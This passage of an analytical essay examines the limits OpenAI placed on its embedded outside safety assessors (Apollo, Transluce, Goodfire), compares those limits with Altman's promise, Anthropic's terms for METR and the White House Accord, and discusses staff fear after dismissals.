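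Apollo is one of the two, but its conversations come with conditions. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company delay or suppress an accurate report that no document supports.

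The comparison with an employee is misleading when it comes to publishing, because employees can't publish confidential findings either. A better baseline is OpenAI's 2025 rules, under which OpenAI had to approve the whole publication. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions. Apollo says OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may hear nothing about the systems that outsiders can't test. Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

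### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Part of this is fair. A cautious start would make sense, because OpenAI had only had a short trial of such a programme and had just suffered a leak about its model designs. Altman also never said when the full access would begin. But Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, despite the lack of a standard. OpenAI could have copied those terms or explained which of them it thought unsafe.

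How the assessors are chosen and what they want from the company also matter. Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the research teams. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce confirms the rule for its own staff and says the purpose is to check for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's position is the most complicated. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's researchers are the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

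Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, published the restrictions it had accepted, and promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI declined. This runs against the theory, which gave reason to expect that groups that depend on a company for access would avoid criticising it. Transluce's access was due to begin in early December, and its report should provide the first direct evidence of whether OpenAI grants an assessor's requests for more access.

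So far OpenAI has faced little more than criticism for offering less than Altman promised. All four organisations signed, and no OpenAI employee is known to have resigned over the terms. The assessors could have refused together until OpenAI matched Anthropic's agreement, since the programme would be less credible without them. But they faced the same free-rider problem as employees, because each had reason to accept. Limited access is more useful to a research group than none, and OpenAI might have found other assessors.

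### Whether staff will still talk

The dismissals may have made it harder for staff to enforce the promise. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns.

Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account publicly. OpenAI, by contrast, says its staff debate safety every day. In an internal memo it gave to NPR, a research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. Management can sincerely believe that staff are free to speak while staff who watched three colleagues leave without a clear explanation keep quiet.

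The rules of the new programme could add to this fear. If an employee approaches Apollo without approval, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the conversation goes any further. That may have seemed a formality in August, but after the dismissals employees could see it as a way to identify whoever came forward. Unlike OpenAI's earlier exit agreements, which discouraged people from speaking after they had left, these rules affect people who still have access to the facts.

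Clear rules could also have the opposite effect. Korbak himself wants companies to set out how staff may deal with auditors. Employees on the approved list now have permission to do so, and he says OpenAI later treated him as if he had lacked it. The result probably depends on who is on the list. If it includes people who disagree with management, assessors may learn more than they did from the summer's informal contacts.

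Even if everyone at OpenAI still cares about the promise, three people who understood what METR needed to see have left, and some of those who remain may be less willing to help. In the simple model, the departures lower the chance that anyone notices a broken promise, and fear among those who remain lowers the chance that anyone acts. The public row had the opposite effect, because it drew journalists' attention to Altman's promise a few weeks before OpenAI announced its programme. Much of the criticism in November compared the programme with his exact words.

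### A promise to a different audience

OpenAI's November announcement presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which it had signed 17 days after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention that promise. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, which requires an outside auditor or evaluator but not employee-like access.

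The two promises had different audiences. Safety researchers could use Altman's words to list every missing form of access. The Trump administration had much more power over OpenAI, but it had asked for less and had no obvious reason to insist on Slack access for METR. By citing the Accord, OpenAI could claim to have kept its word to the administration, which could do it more harm than the researchers could.

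ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats the reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. OpenAI's sentence doesn't show this, since a company can mention a commitment without having acted because of it. Legal pressure was also growing, and California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have prompted the programme, because OpenAI had said in October that it would soon announce collaborations with outside organisations.

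The Accord did not have to replace the earlier promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the company's September commitment and the Accord, and describes METR's access as employee-like. OpenAI could have done the same and called its pilots a first step towards Altman's promise. It could still do so, since it told NPR that access will deepen, but that statement does not commit it to a date or a particular form of access.
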